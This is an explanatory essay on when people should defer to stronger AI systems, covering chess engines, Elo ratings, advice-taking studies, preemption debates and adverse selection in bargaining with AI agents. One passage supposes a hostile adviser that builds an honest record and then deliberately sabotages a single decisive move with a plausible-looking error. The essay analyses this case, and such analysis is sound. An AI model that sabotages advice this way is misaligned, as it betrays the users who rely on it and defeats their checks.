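# Human deference to stronger AI systems: advice, moves and offers that people cannot evaluate

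## People facing a system they cannot check

Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any person, and general-purpose AI models now advise people about health, money and work and bargain on their behalf. People who deal with a much stronger system often cannot tell whether a recommendation, move or offer is good. They can judge it as best they can, or they can defer, which means going along with it on the assumption that the system's judgment is better than their own. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study when deference is sensible, how often people defer and what they lose by it, and much of their evidence comes from games.

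The stronger system may be the person's adviser, opponent or counterparty (the other side of a bargain). Its role affects what the person can check, as three invented cases show.

A club chess player may consult an *engine*, a program that plays chess and scores positions, during a training game. She expects to recapture a knight, but the engine recommends a quiet pawn move. She can see that the move is legal and can work through the obvious replies three or four moves ahead. The recommendation rests on sequences of fifteen moves or more, which she cannot follow, and the engine gives a score but no reasons.

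Another player meets a far stronger program in a ten-minute game online. On move twenty, the program gives up a bishop for nothing that he can see. Taking it would put him a bishop ahead, but he would need an hour to work out whether taking it loses by force, and he has four minutes left. He could take the bishop, leave it, reasoning that strong programs do not give bishops away, or resign.

A woman selling a van receives an offer of £6,200 from a dealer's negotiating program and has an hour to reply. She knows the lowest price she would accept, and she can look up a few similar vans. She cannot see what the program has inferred from several thousand earlier sales, or how high the dealer has authorised it to go. Unlike the club player's engine, the program works for someone whose interests run against hers. If the dealer bids mainly on vans that are worth more than the bid, sellers who accept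 will tend to lose by it. Economists call this *adverse selection*, the loss that arises when a better-informed party proposes or accepts mainly the deals that favour itself.

### Deference and what resembles it

*Deference* here means acting on another party's judgement instead of one's own, in the belief that the other party knows more about the subject at hand. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition on which someone is an authority for a given person in a given domain if they are actually much better placed to know about it and able to help that person. On that definition, a chess engine can be an authority on chess for a club player, but it is not an authority on vans for anyone.

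The *evaluation gap* is the difference between what a system can work out about a choice and what the person can check in the time available. More time or skill narrows it. A wide gap does no harm by itself. For example, people accept a calculator's product of two six-digit numbers without redoing the multiplication. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) counts this as legitimate authority because the user understands well enough what a calculator does and what it cannot do.

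*Costly deference* is deference that leaves a person worse off than acting on their own judgement would have. The comparison is with what that person would otherwise have done, however poor, not with perfect play. The opposite failure, ignoring advice that would have improved the decision, is called *underuse of advice* and is common. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people typically give their own estimate too much weight relative to an adviser's, and one proposed explanation is that they know their own reasons but cannot see the adviser's. An evaluation gap can therefore reduce a system's influence as well as increase it.

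Someone who cannot check the substance of a recommendation may rely instead on the system's *apparent confidence*, which is how sure it seems from its wording, numbers or play, whether or not it is reliable. Apparent confidence is a sound guide only if the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the claims to which a well-calibrated system assigns 80 per cent confidence are true.

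Deference, as the term is used here, is hard to recognise from outside because it includes a belief, which behaviour alone does not reveal. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as something people do, distinct from the trust they feel, since a person may lean on a system merely to save time. If the player facing the sacrifice resigns in a position he could have held, he may have deferred, or he may have calculated and got a hard position wrong. If the van seller accepts £600 too little, she may have assumed that the program knew the market, she may not care whether a machine treats her fairly, or she may never find out that she lost anything. An experiment that records only the bad outcome cannot distinguish between these explanations.

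### Engine scores and Elo ratings

An engine explores its own possible moves, then the opponent's replies, and gives each resulting position a number. It chooses the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply, then repeats the search one half-move deeper. Chess has so many possible moves that a complete search can reach a depth of only perhaps eight to ten half-moves, according to the documentation for Stockfish, the leading open-source engine. Stockfish therefore discards most branches early and searches the rest much more deeply. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per half-move, although a position usually offers 20 to 40. Stockfish outputs a preferred move and a score, and the websites that display them add words such as "blunder".

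Engines give scores in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +1.00 once meant an advantage of one pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied the scale to results, so that +1.00 now means a 50 per cent chance of winning and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. They fitted the scale to games that Stockfish played against itself, and they note that the chances depend on the opponent and the time limit.

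Between people the same number settles much less. A forum post on the chess site Lichess, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the site's own conversion:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

At 100 centipawns this is about 59 per cent. On Stockfish's curve, the side with +1.00 wins half its games and draws nearly all the others, scoring about 75 points in a hundred games.

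An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With an 800-point gap, the exponent is −2 and E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The weaker player's expected scores are about 0.09 and 0.01. A draw counts as half a win, so 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

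A chess rating is meaningful only relative to the ratings of players who have faced the same pool of opponents. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives one version of Stockfish a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, because the two lists use different starting positions and different sets of games. Neither rating can be compared with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest classical chess rating any human has held, because Carlsen earned it against people.

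### How researchers measure deference

The simplest measure of deference is the *follow rate*, the share of cases in which people adopt the advice. It is of little use unless researchers report it separately for correct and incorrect advice. For example, if an adviser is right in 80 positions out of 100, player A might follow it in 72 of those 80 and in 4 of the 20 where it is wrong, while player B follows it in 60 of the 80 and 16 of the 20. Both have an overall follow rate of 76 per cent. But A follows 90 per cent of the correct advice and 20 per cent of the incorrect, while B follows 75 per cent of the correct and 80 per cent of the incorrect. B is therefore slightly more likely to follow the adviser when it is wrong.

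Researchers do not always separate how often people follow AI advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people make this distinction. Eight of them also reported how often people agreed with the system, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer, but neither figure depends on whether the system was right. In 20 of the 22, participants gave their own answer, saw the advice, and could then revise. The first answer matters because researchers cannot infer reliance when it already matches the system's, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. When the two answers differ, the informative measures are how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it against wrong advice.

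A drawback of the design is that people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may make them more reluctant to change it. Outside the laboratory, people often see the advice before they have formed a view. Nearly all the participants were novices recruited online, and about a third of the experiments used a simulated system.

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

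weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, hears 500 km from an adviser and settles on 450. They moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. A negative weight means that they moved away from it, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) interprets as a sign of distrust. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a first estimate of 490, advice of 500 and a final answer of 510 give a weight of 2.

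In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon. On average, they gave a weight of 0.44 to advice from an algorithm and 0.31 to advice from another clinician. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a way to interpret such weights. If people weight each source by how precise they think it is, a weight of *w* implies that they consider the adviser *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as themselves. That ratio is about 0.8 for the algorithm and about 0.45 for the other clinician. So the clinicians trusted the algorithm more than a colleague, but still acted as if it were somewhat less precise than they were. Whether they should have relied on it more depends on how accurate it was, which can't be determined from the weights.

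Opponents and counterparties give no advice, so researchers have to look for deference in how people respond to their moves and offers. In a game, they can count how often people resign positions that an engine scores as level, or decline sacrifices that were unsound. In a bargain, they can record whether the person accepts and, if not, the size of the counteroffer. If the van seller had meant to ask £7,000 but replied with £6,500 after the program offered £6,200, she would have moved five-eighths of the way to the program's figure. These measures are weaker than a follow rate, because a counteroffer close to the program's may reflect either respect for its knowledge of the market or a wish to finish quickly.

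### Why so much of the evidence comes from games

To show that deference led to a worse choice, researchers have to know what the better choice was, and in chess and Go they nearly do. For chess endings with few pieces, databases hold the exact result of every position. Elsewhere, a strong engine evaluates moves far more accurately than the people who play them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) gives further reasons for using chess to study human decisions. Programs had clearly surpassed people by 2005. Websites store the positions players faced, the moves they chose and the time they took, for more than a billion games in 2019 alone. Ratings measure skill accurately from beginner to world champion, so researchers can see whether behaviour changes with the size of the evaluation gap.

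Ordinary decisions lack much of this. A chess player wants to win, and the rules define winning, but a person who asks whether to change career may have no settled aim by which to judge the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance is harder to detect in such matters and may have larger consequences. Chess is also strictly competitive, and both players can see the whole position, whereas in a sale both sides can gain and each knows things the other does not. Even in chess, better results with a program's help do not show how well person and program work together, since a player who copies every move from an engine will win more games but contribute nothing. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) distinguish results from the quality of the collaboration in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 lines of recent research.

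### How large the gap is

In chess, the gap between people and programs has become too large to measure directly. The Stockfish developers call it almost impossible to rate their program on the human scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to collect a handful of wins and draws. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,200 points below an opponent scores about one point in a thousand games. Programs also continue to improve. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18, according to its release notes.

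Handicap games better show how much stronger engines are than people. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, plays people after removing one or more of its pieces. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost one match 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9½–4½ with an extra rook. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to opponents about 340 and 130 points stronger than Nakamura, even after the handicap, though the matches were short and the games quick. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, on a scale that compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. By March 2026 the project was offering titled players still larger handicaps of two knights, or a queen in return for one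 knight, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

General AI models have no comparable scale for advice or bargaining. Lange points to medical systems that read scans faster than doctors and in some cases more accurately. Unlike a chess engine, a language model can also explain its recommendation. But Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that a fluent explanation of a chess move may be wrong, or unrelated to the process that produced the move. Such an explanation doesn't help people evaluate the recommendation, and may make it harder for them to notice that they can't.

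Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared how well two of the company's models bargained when they bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Afterwards, the employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Because the employees did no haggling themselves, the study does not show how much better either model bargains than a person.

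## When it is reasonable to defer to a stronger system

The club player whose engine recommends a quiet pawn move can have good reason to play it without understanding it. Her case for deferring rests on four premises:

1. The engine is right more often than she is about choices of this kind.
2. It is aiming at what she wants.
3. Its advice suits what she will do next.
4. She cannot pick out the cases in which it is wrong.

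If all four premises are true, she will do better on average by always following the engine than by following her own judgement. She will also do better than if she followed it only when its advice looked right to her, because she cannot judge a move well enough from her impression of it. If any premise is false, the argument fails, although she may have another reason to take the advice.

### The system's record

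People need to defer only when they and the system disagree, so the decision should depend on how often the system is right in those cases. That figure can be well below its overall accuracy. Suppose a system answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions, they will disagree on about 23. The system will be right in about 19 of those (0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19) and the person in about 4 (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). The person should still defer, because the system is right in about 83 per cent of the disagreements, but can expect to give up a correct answer in about one disagreement in six.

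Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can weigh their arguments, see which side other experts take, consult credentials, look for interests that might distort a judgement, and check past performance. Goldman thinks past performance may be the best guide. Although checking it seems to require the expertise that the novice lacks, he argues that some facts become easier to check with time. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Chess engines pass this sort of test easily, because everyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, even though few people can judge an engine's twentieth move.

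Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, explains that such a record lets a weaker player predict the result of a game but not the moves. He could not guess Garry Kasparov's next move any better than he could guess a lesser grandmaster's, because in both cases he would just look for the best move he could find. Yet he could predict that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a visitor whose local friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city cannot predict each turn, but can be confident that they will get there. The prediction depends on knowing what the friend is trying to do and trusting that he can do it.

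One reader of the essay objected that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole, and nobody concludes that gravity is intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict where the pinball goes, but that to predict Kasparov's win, one has to know that he is trying to win, not just the odds of each of his moves.

A record of wins is better evidence that a system is strong overall than that any single move is good. Kasparov, for example, could play a poor twentieth move and still beat almost anyone. A person deciding whether to defer on one choice therefore needs to know how well the system does on similar choices. Lange argues that people should withhold deference when a question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, or when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.

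A second opinion helps only if it is at least partly independent of the first. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the rule for how much new evidence should change a probability. Suppose an expert endorses true claims of some kind 80 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent of the time. An endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, and should raise a novice's probability from 50 to 80 per cent. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same view, the ratio becomes 16 to 1 and the probability rises to about 94 per cent. But if the second expert simply repeats the first, as when the same engine is run twice, the novice should stay at 80 per cent. The same holds if the second expert agrees with the first only some of the time, so long as agreement is just as likely when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

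Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic above is correct for the cases it describes, and the dispute is over how many real cases are like them. A novice will seldom know how two experts, or two AI models, came to agree.

Arguments are a less certain guide to expertise than results. A novice who cannot follow a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and Goldman accepts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth delivery, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce without knowing more. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices have little hope of settling a dispute between experts by assessing the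 issue themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts instead will reliably give them a better-justified view.

That pessimism makes sense for disputes in which nobody ever learns who was right, but it makes less sense for chess, where every game ends in a result. Questions about health or careers fall in between, because the outcome often comes late and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to.

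Some philosophers object to treating AI systems as authorities at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even a highly accurate system does not have genuine expertise. The four-premise argument is compatible with this claim, because it requires the system to be right more often than the person. Something without expertise, such as a barometer, can meet that condition.

### Shared aims and follow-through

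When a system's aims conflict with those of the person it advises, its superior ability is a reason against deferring to it. If the visitor's friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the friend could use his knowledge of the city to send the visitor down a street that floods or toward a bridge that is closed.

Conflicts of interest are often milder than this and can distort even sincere advice. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The figures do not show that anyone lied, since companies may, for instance, have funded trials of more promising drugs. But a patient who knew only the sponsor would have had reason to read the two groups of papers differently. Goldman notes that interests are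 among the easier things for a novice to find out, except when a whole field shares the same bias.

Even a chess engine may not serve all of a player's aims. It looks for the move that gives the best result in the game, but the club player is playing a training game and also wants to improve. If she copied all the engine's moves, she would win but learn little. Lange makes a similar point about professionals, whose expertise may decline if they stop reasoning for themselves.

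A person whose aims differ only partly from a system's can defer to it about the facts and still make the decision herself. A medical system might recommend the treatment with the longest expected survival to a patient who cares more about being well enough to travel this summer. She can accept its estimate of how long she would live with each treatment, ask how each would make her feel, and then choose the treatment the system ranked second. This works only if the system gives her the estimates as well as the recommendation, and if she trusts that the estimates are honest.

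The premise about what she will do next fails when good advice takes skill to carry out. The friend who knows the city may take a fast route through back streets, but if he has to get out halfway and leave the visitor to drive, the main road would have been better. Similarly, an engine assesses a move on the assumption that strong moves will follow it, so the strongest move can be poor advice for a weaker player. The premise still holds if she can ask the engine about every later move too, which she usually can in a training game but not in a tournament.

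### An apparent mistake

The hardest moment to defer is when the advice looks wrong. Suppose that when the club player and her engine prefer different moves, the engine's is the better one 95 per cent of the time. This time she sees what looks like a refutation, a reply that seems to win a piece. She is good enough to find an apparent refutation for 90 per cent of bad moves, but she also finds one for 20 per cent of good moves, because she misses the defence. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the engine's move is bad is

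(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 0.19

In 1,000 such disagreements, the engine's move would be bad in 50 and good in 950. She would see a refutation for 45 of the bad moves and 190 of the good ones, so about 19 per cent of the refutations she saw (45 of 235) would be real. If she always followed the engine, she would play the better move 950 times. If she overruled it whenever she saw a refutation, she would avoid 45 bad moves but reject 190 good ones, and would play the better move 805 times.

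Her refutation is evidence, since it nearly quadruples the chance that the move is bad, but it is too weak to outweigh the engine's record. If a stronger player saw false refutations for only 2 per cent of good moves, an apparent refutation would mean a 70 per cent chance that the move was bad, and she should overrule the engine. How far the fourth premise holds therefore depends on the person as well as the system. It can also fail for someone with no skill who knows a relevant fact. For example, a patient who has secretly stopped taking a drug knows something about her blood pressure that the system advising her does not. Lange also lists having an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider as a ground for withholding deference.

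Whether she should defer depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the odds. With a 19 per cent chance that the move is bad, she should still play it if playing a bad move would do as much harm as rejecting a good one. If playing a bad move would do more than about 4.2 times as much harm (0.81 / 0.19), she should reject it. A patient might reasonably refuse a treatment that was probably right if being wrong about it would be fatal and waiting a week for a second opinion would do little harm.

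All of this assumes that the adviser's mistakes are honest ones. Suppose instead there is a 10 per cent chance that the adviser is hostile and has picked this moment to give bad advice on purpose. The chance of a bad move, before she looks for a refutation, rises from 5 per cent to 14.5 per cent (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05). After she sees one, it is

(0.145 × 0.90) / (0.145 × 0.90 + 0.855 × 0.20) = 0.1305 / 0.3015 ≈ 0.43

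She should still play the move if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, but the case for it is only slightly stronger than the case against. At a 14 per cent chance of hostility, she should not play it.

The phrase "at this moment" matters in that example because an adviser that gives honest advice in 999 positions and sabotages the thousandth would have an excellent record, which would not protect the player in the one position that mattered. A capable saboteur would also choose bad moves that look sound. Suppose the player thinks she sees a refutation for only 20 per cent of deliberate mistakes, the same rate as for good moves. Her checking would then give her almost no defence against sabotage, though it is a useful supplement to an honest engine. With an honest adviser, finding nothing wrong brings the chance of a bad move below 1 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of this kind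 of sabotage, the chance of a bad move is still 11 per cent after she finds nothing wrong.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether the player should still give her refutation any weight once she decides to trust the engine. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons on the question, a view known as *preemption*. She models it on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. She argues that people have to trust their own faculties, because any test of those faculties would have to use them. Other people's faculties are much like their own, so consistency requires some trust in those too, and another person's belief is always at least a weak reason to believe the same thing. If people conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone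 else believes than by working it out themselves, they should take that belief on authority and stop counting their other reasons for or against it.

*Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book that set out Zagzebski's theory, explains a further condition. My reason for adopting the authority's belief must not depend on what the belief is. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe that.

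The main argument for preemption, as Lange sets it out, is that if an authority reliably outperforms you, any compromise between its judgement and yours risks making you less accurate. The player who overrules her engine at every apparent refutation falls from 950 good choices to 805, but this is because she gives her refutation too much weight. A player who weighs it correctly arrives at 19 per cent, plays the engine's move and loses no accuracy. The argument therefore shows that people should not overrate their own reasons, but it does not show that they should set them aside.

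The alternative is the *total evidence* view, on which the authority's judgement is one very weighty reason among others. Both views lead to the same move in the example, but they can differ when the stakes are uneven. A player who strictly discards her refutation still puts the chance of a bad move at 5 per cent, so she will play it unless a bad move would do more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. On the total evidence view, the threshold is 4.2 times. If the move risks her queen and the alternative would lose her half a pawn, she should play the move if she discards her refutation and reject it if she weighs all the evidence.

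Critics have found other difficulties with preemption. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2016) considers a person who already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. Preemption requires her to give up those reasons and believe it only because the authority does, which seems to leave her worse off than before she asked. Lange, who defends a total evidence view, thinks the problems are more serious with AI. A doctor can usually reconstruct some of a human specialist's reasoning, but if she defers to an opaque diagnostic system, she gives up her own reasons and may receive none in return. Users may also assume that a system with a strong record has already accounted for whatever they know, and so fail to mention a fact that would have changed its answer.

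Defenders of preemption can reply that deference has limits. If a trusted doctor suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. That is sensible, but to notice that the prescription is absurd, patients have to use the judgement they were supposed to have set aside. Checking for absurdity also works less well with chess engines than with doctors, because strong engines quite often play moves that look absurd but turn out to be excellent.

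*To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's. The worked example supports a similar conclusion. When a person's own reasons are very weak, weighing them takes effort, invites overconfidence and will rarely change the decision, so ignoring them is a good rule of thumb. It becomes a bad rule when she has information that the system lacks, or when one kind of mistake would harm her far more than the other.

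### Offers from someone who knows more

When a person bargains with a stronger system, the two do not share the same aims, because the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one. The system's judgement is still informative, but its willingness to trade is often evidence against accepting the deal, whereas an adviser's recommendation is evidence in favour of the thing recommended.

*Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a shopper who gets a rug for far less than she expected to pay. Most people in her place would feel uneasy, because the seller's acceptance suggests that the rug is worse than they thought. Economists call the loss from such a deal the *winner's curse*, a term that comes from auctions. According to *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988), three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield introduced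 the idea in 1971 to explain poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. If several companies estimate how much oil lies under a tract, some will guess too high, and the company that guesses highest tends to win. The winner's estimate is therefore probably too high, even if the estimates are right on average.

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman turned this into a bargaining problem in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (1984) and later work. A buyer wants to take over a company that is drilling for oil. Depending on what the drilling finds, the company is worth anything from 0 to 100 dollars a share to its present owners, with every value equally likely. It is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer, who would run it better. The owners know the true value. The buyer does not, and must decide on a single offer, which the owners will accept if it at least matches the value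 to them.

A buyer who offers 60 for the company loses 15 on average if the offer succeeds. The owners will accept 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. Companies in that range are worth 30 on average to their owners and 1.5 times as much to the buyer, so the buyer pays 60 for something worth 45 on average. Most people overlook this. They reason that the company is worth 50 on average to its owners and therefore 75 to the buyer, so an offer of 60 should leave both sides better off.

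Any offer above zero loses money on average. If the owners accept an offer of *B*, the company is worth an average of *B*/2 to them and 3*B*/4 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of *B*/4. Since owners accept with probability *B*/100, the expected loss from making the offer is *B*²/400, or 9 dollars a share for an offer of 60. The buyer does best by offering nothing, even though every possible company would be worth more to the buyer than to its owners.

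People do badly on this problem. Thaler reports that over 90 per cent of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive offer, and that most offered between 50 and 75. The 66 people who had money at stake offered somewhat less than the 123 who answered without payment, but the pattern was much the same. Practice hardly helped in a later experiment, in which 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and learned after each one what the company had been worth and how much they had gained or lost. Five learned to offer a dollar or less. The rest showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly in the last few rounds.

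In *Overcoming the winner's curse*, Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf argue that the error persists partly because outcomes vary. A buyer who offers 60 makes a profit whenever the company is worth between 40 and 60 to its owners, which is the case for a third of accepted offers. These profits are frequent enough that a buyer can mistake a bad policy for a good one that has had some bad luck.

People bid too much even when there is no seller, so the mistake does not require trusting the seller too much or forgetting that the seller knows more. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) replaced the seller with 100 cards, which carried the values 0 to 99. Participants named a bid and turned over one card. If the bid at least matched the card, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the card's value. The arithmetic was the same as in the company problem, and the average bid was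 still between 29 and 39, depending on the version. People made the correct bid, zero, between 8 and 40 per cent of the time across versions. Fuller instructions with more examples helped.

The researchers also tried a much simpler version in which every card was worth either 0 or 99. A bid of 99 was then equally likely to win 49.5 or lose 99, yet many people still bid. When the researchers offered other participants the same gambles as lotteries with stated odds, about 80 per cent chose correctly. People could evaluate the gamble once they saw it, but they had trouble working out, before they bid, what they could infer from a successful bid.

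So buyers in the company problem lose money by making an error in a hard problem, without deferring to anyone. In Samuelson and Bazerman's working paper, uninformed buyers mistakenly acted as if the sellers knew no more than they did. When informed sellers named the price, they failed to take full advantage of what they knew. A person may therefore lose less in such a bargain with another person than with a program that fully exploits its information.

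Evidence from real markets is more mixed. Thaler describes a study which found that companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico issued between 1954 and 1969. A second study of the same sales used different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and found that the companies profited overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more if they had bid less. Experience seems to protect people mainly in the setting where they acquired it. Construction managers, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students in a laboratory auction. The experimenters suggested that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade and had nothing to apply when the familiar cues were missing.

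### Why trade can still be good for both sides

Adverse selection can destroy a whole market as well as spoil a single deal. Akerlof (1970) explained how in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars, whose owners know more about their faults than buyers do. Suppose, using the figures from the company problem, that vans are worth between 0 and 100 to their owners and 50% more to buyers, who cannot tell a good van from a bad one. The average van is worth 75 to a buyer, so buyers offer 75. At that price, owners of vans worth more than 75 keep them. The vans left on sale are worth 37.5 on average to their owners and about 56 to buyers, so buyers lower their offer to 56. Owners of vans worth more than 56 then withdraw, the average falls again, and buyers will pay only 42. This continues until nothing sells, although every van would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

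*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved more generally that if cautious traders have already made every exchange that benefits them all, and each then learns something privately, they will not agree to any further trade, however different their information. If one investor offers to sell shares at 50 because of something he has heard, a rational buyer will wonder what he heard, and if she is still eager to buy, he should wonder what she knows. With no other reason to trade, each can gain only at the other's expense, so they cannot both be right to expect a gain.

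The theorem depends on strong assumptions. One is that the traders are fully rational, and the experiments on the company problem show how far from rational people can be. Another, which Milgrom and Stokey stress, is that the acceptability of the trade is *common knowledge*: everyone finds it acceptable, everyone knows that everyone does, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The assumption that matters most for everyday bargains is that nobody had anything to gain from trade before the private information arrived. The woman selling her van would rather have the money, and the dealer has customers who would rather have a van, so they have a reason to trade other than outguessing each other.

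Such gains make trade worthwhile when they exceed the loss from adverse selection. In the company problem, offers would become profitable if the company were worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to its owners, instead of 1.5 times as much. At 2.5 times, an accepted offer of 60 would buy a company worth 75 to the buyer on average. Trade also becomes possible if even the worst item is worth something. Charness and Levin ran a version with cards worth 20 to 119, in which the best bid was 40. That bid wins cards worth an average of 30 to the seller and 45 to the buyer, for an average profit of 5. Most of the potential gain is still lost, because four cards in five are worth more than 40 and are never sold.

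The van seller has an advantage over the buyer in the company problem because she has a good idea of what the van is worth to her. If it is worth £5,500 to her, accepting £6,200 leaves her £700 better off than keeping it, and she can know this without trusting the dealer's program, whatever it has inferred from earlier sales. She cannot tell whether the dealer would have paid £7,000. Her £5,500 may also rest on a guess about what other buyers would offer. If the program bids mainly when such guesses are too low, its offer is a reason for her to raise her guess before she replies.

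## Whether players follow advice from a stronger player or program

A club player who overruled her engine whenever she thought she saw a flaw in its move would play worse than one who always followed it. In one experiment, tournament players made a similar mistake by keeping their own answers about half the time when a far stronger player disagreed. In other studies, players accepted a program's suggestions too readily. How readily players take advice seems to depend on what they have already decided, what they stand to gain and how easily they can get the advice.

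### Players with a view of their own

In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) recruited 102 regular tournament players in Lebanon and showed them 20 positions from past games. For each position, the players chose whether White or Black was ahead and whether the lead was 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. An engine's evaluation determined the correct answer. The players had eight minutes to assess ten positions, then saw another person's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to change their own.

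Both advisers were human. One was an International Master rated 2335, stronger than any of the participants, who got 75 per cent of the positions right. The other was an unrated casual player who got 15 per cent right, worse than guessing. About half the participants knew which adviser's answers they were looking at. The rest knew only that the answers were equally likely to have come from either adviser.

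Participants left about three-quarters of their answers unchanged, in many cases because the adviser agreed with them. When participants knew that the master disagreed with them, the lower-rated half kept their own answer 47 per cent of the time, adopted the master's 39 per cent of the time and moved part of the way 12 per cent of the time. The higher-rated half kept their own answer 53 per cent of the time and adopted the master's 43 per cent of the time. Only one of the four answers was correct, so moving part of the way was always wrong when the master was right, although it makes sense for a numerical estimate.

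Participants were right to be more sceptical of the casual player. When they disagreed with that player, lower-rated participants adopted the player's answer 14 per cent of the time and higher-rated participants 10 per cent. When participants did not know who the adviser was, they showed no ability to tell good advice from bad.

The master's advice raised both groups' scores by 9.6 percentage points, from 32.9 to 42.5 per cent for the lower-rated players and from 41.2 to 50.8 per cent for the higher-rated. Bouacida and colleagues calculated that both groups would have scored about 73 per cent in the rounds with the master if they had followed every adviser who was right more often than they were, and ignored the rest. The lower-rated players lost 30 points by ignoring good advice, and the higher-rated players lost 22. The lower-rated players did not reject advice more often than the others,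 but the answers they kept were more often wrong, so each refusal lowered their scores more.

The size of that difference is uncertain. The calculation leaves out the rounds with the casual player, but under the rule, many participants who did not know who was advising them would have had to adopt that player's bad answers too. Among participants who did know, the losses were 28 and 21 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reason for the refusals is also unclear. Bouacida and colleagues suggest overconfidence or a wish to stay in control, but participants who said in a questionnaire that they liked being in control were no more likely to keep their answers.

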